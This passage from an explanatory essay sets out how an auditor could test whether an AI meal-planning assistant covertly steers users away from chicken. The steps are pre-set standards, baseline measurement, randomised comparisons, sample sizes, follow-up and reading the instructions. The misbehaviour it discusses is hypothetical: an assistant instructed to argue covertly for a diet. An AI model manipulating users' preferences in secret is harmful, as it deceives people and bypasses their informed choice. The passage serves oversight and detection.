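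The researchers couldn't find any confirmed cases of users coming to disown a value judgment, so they couldn't test their method on one. The result of zero could therefore mean that such cases are very rare in one week of conversations, or that the method can't recognise them.

### Carrying out an audit

Suppose a company runs a meal-planning assistant, and users complain that it is trying to put them off chicken. The auditor should write down the standard before seeing any results. The standard might allow the assistant to answer questions about farming accurately, and to argue for a diet if a user asks it to, but not to argue for one covertly. The auditor should also decide in advance how large an effect would call for a closer look. Otherwise, the company could see the results first and then choose a standard it already meets.

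Next, the auditor measures how much people's choices vary without the assistant. She asks people who don't use it to make the same food choices several times over two months, and repeats some questions within a sitting. When two answers from the same sitting differ, the cause is probably noise, since little else could have changed. If answers differ more as the weeks pass, people's preferences may be changing. She should also ask what they believe about farms, how much they mind animals suffering, and why they chose as they did.

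The auditor needs random assignment to find out what the assistant itself does. The company could invite new users into a study and randomly give half of them the current assistant and half a version without the suspect instructions. New users are better than existing ones, whose tastes the assistant may already have changed. If 30 percent of the first group choose lentils after two months and 24 percent of the second group do, the instructions probably raised the share by about 6 percentage points, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The company should get participants' consent and shouldn't expose anyone to a method it already has good reason to think is harmful.

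The smaller the effect, the more people an auditor needs to detect it. Suppose opinion is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, and she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a difference of 21 points, like the one after the open political conversation, she needs roughly 90 people in each group. For a difference of 1 point, like the one from eight weeks of covert arguments, she needs about 39,000 in each group. She can reduce these numbers by asking more precise questions and using people's answers from before the study began. But a small study that finds no difference is poor evidence that a covert influence had no effect.

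Some months later, the auditor should ask the participants again, including those who have stopped using the assistant, to see how much of the change has lasted. Once she has explained how the assistant worked, she can ask whether they approve. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend interviewing users and studying their conversations over several sessions, and suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time.

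Finally, the auditor examines the process by reading the assistant's instructions, finding out what the company trained it to maximise, and following some users' conversations over several weeks, with their permission. She checks whether the assistant's claims about farms are true and whether it regularly leaves out facts on the other side. She can run another randomised comparison, in which half the participants see the assistant's instructions before they start. If those people change their diets much less than the others, the assistant's influence probably depended partly on secrecy.

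An auditor who can see the assistant's instructions should read them first, though she needs the other evidence to judge how much they mattered. If the instructions tell the assistant to argue covertly against chicken, the company has broken the standard, however little its users' preferences changed. Even a small average effect may involve many people, since a shift of one percentage point among ten million users is equivalent to 100,000 people changing their answer.
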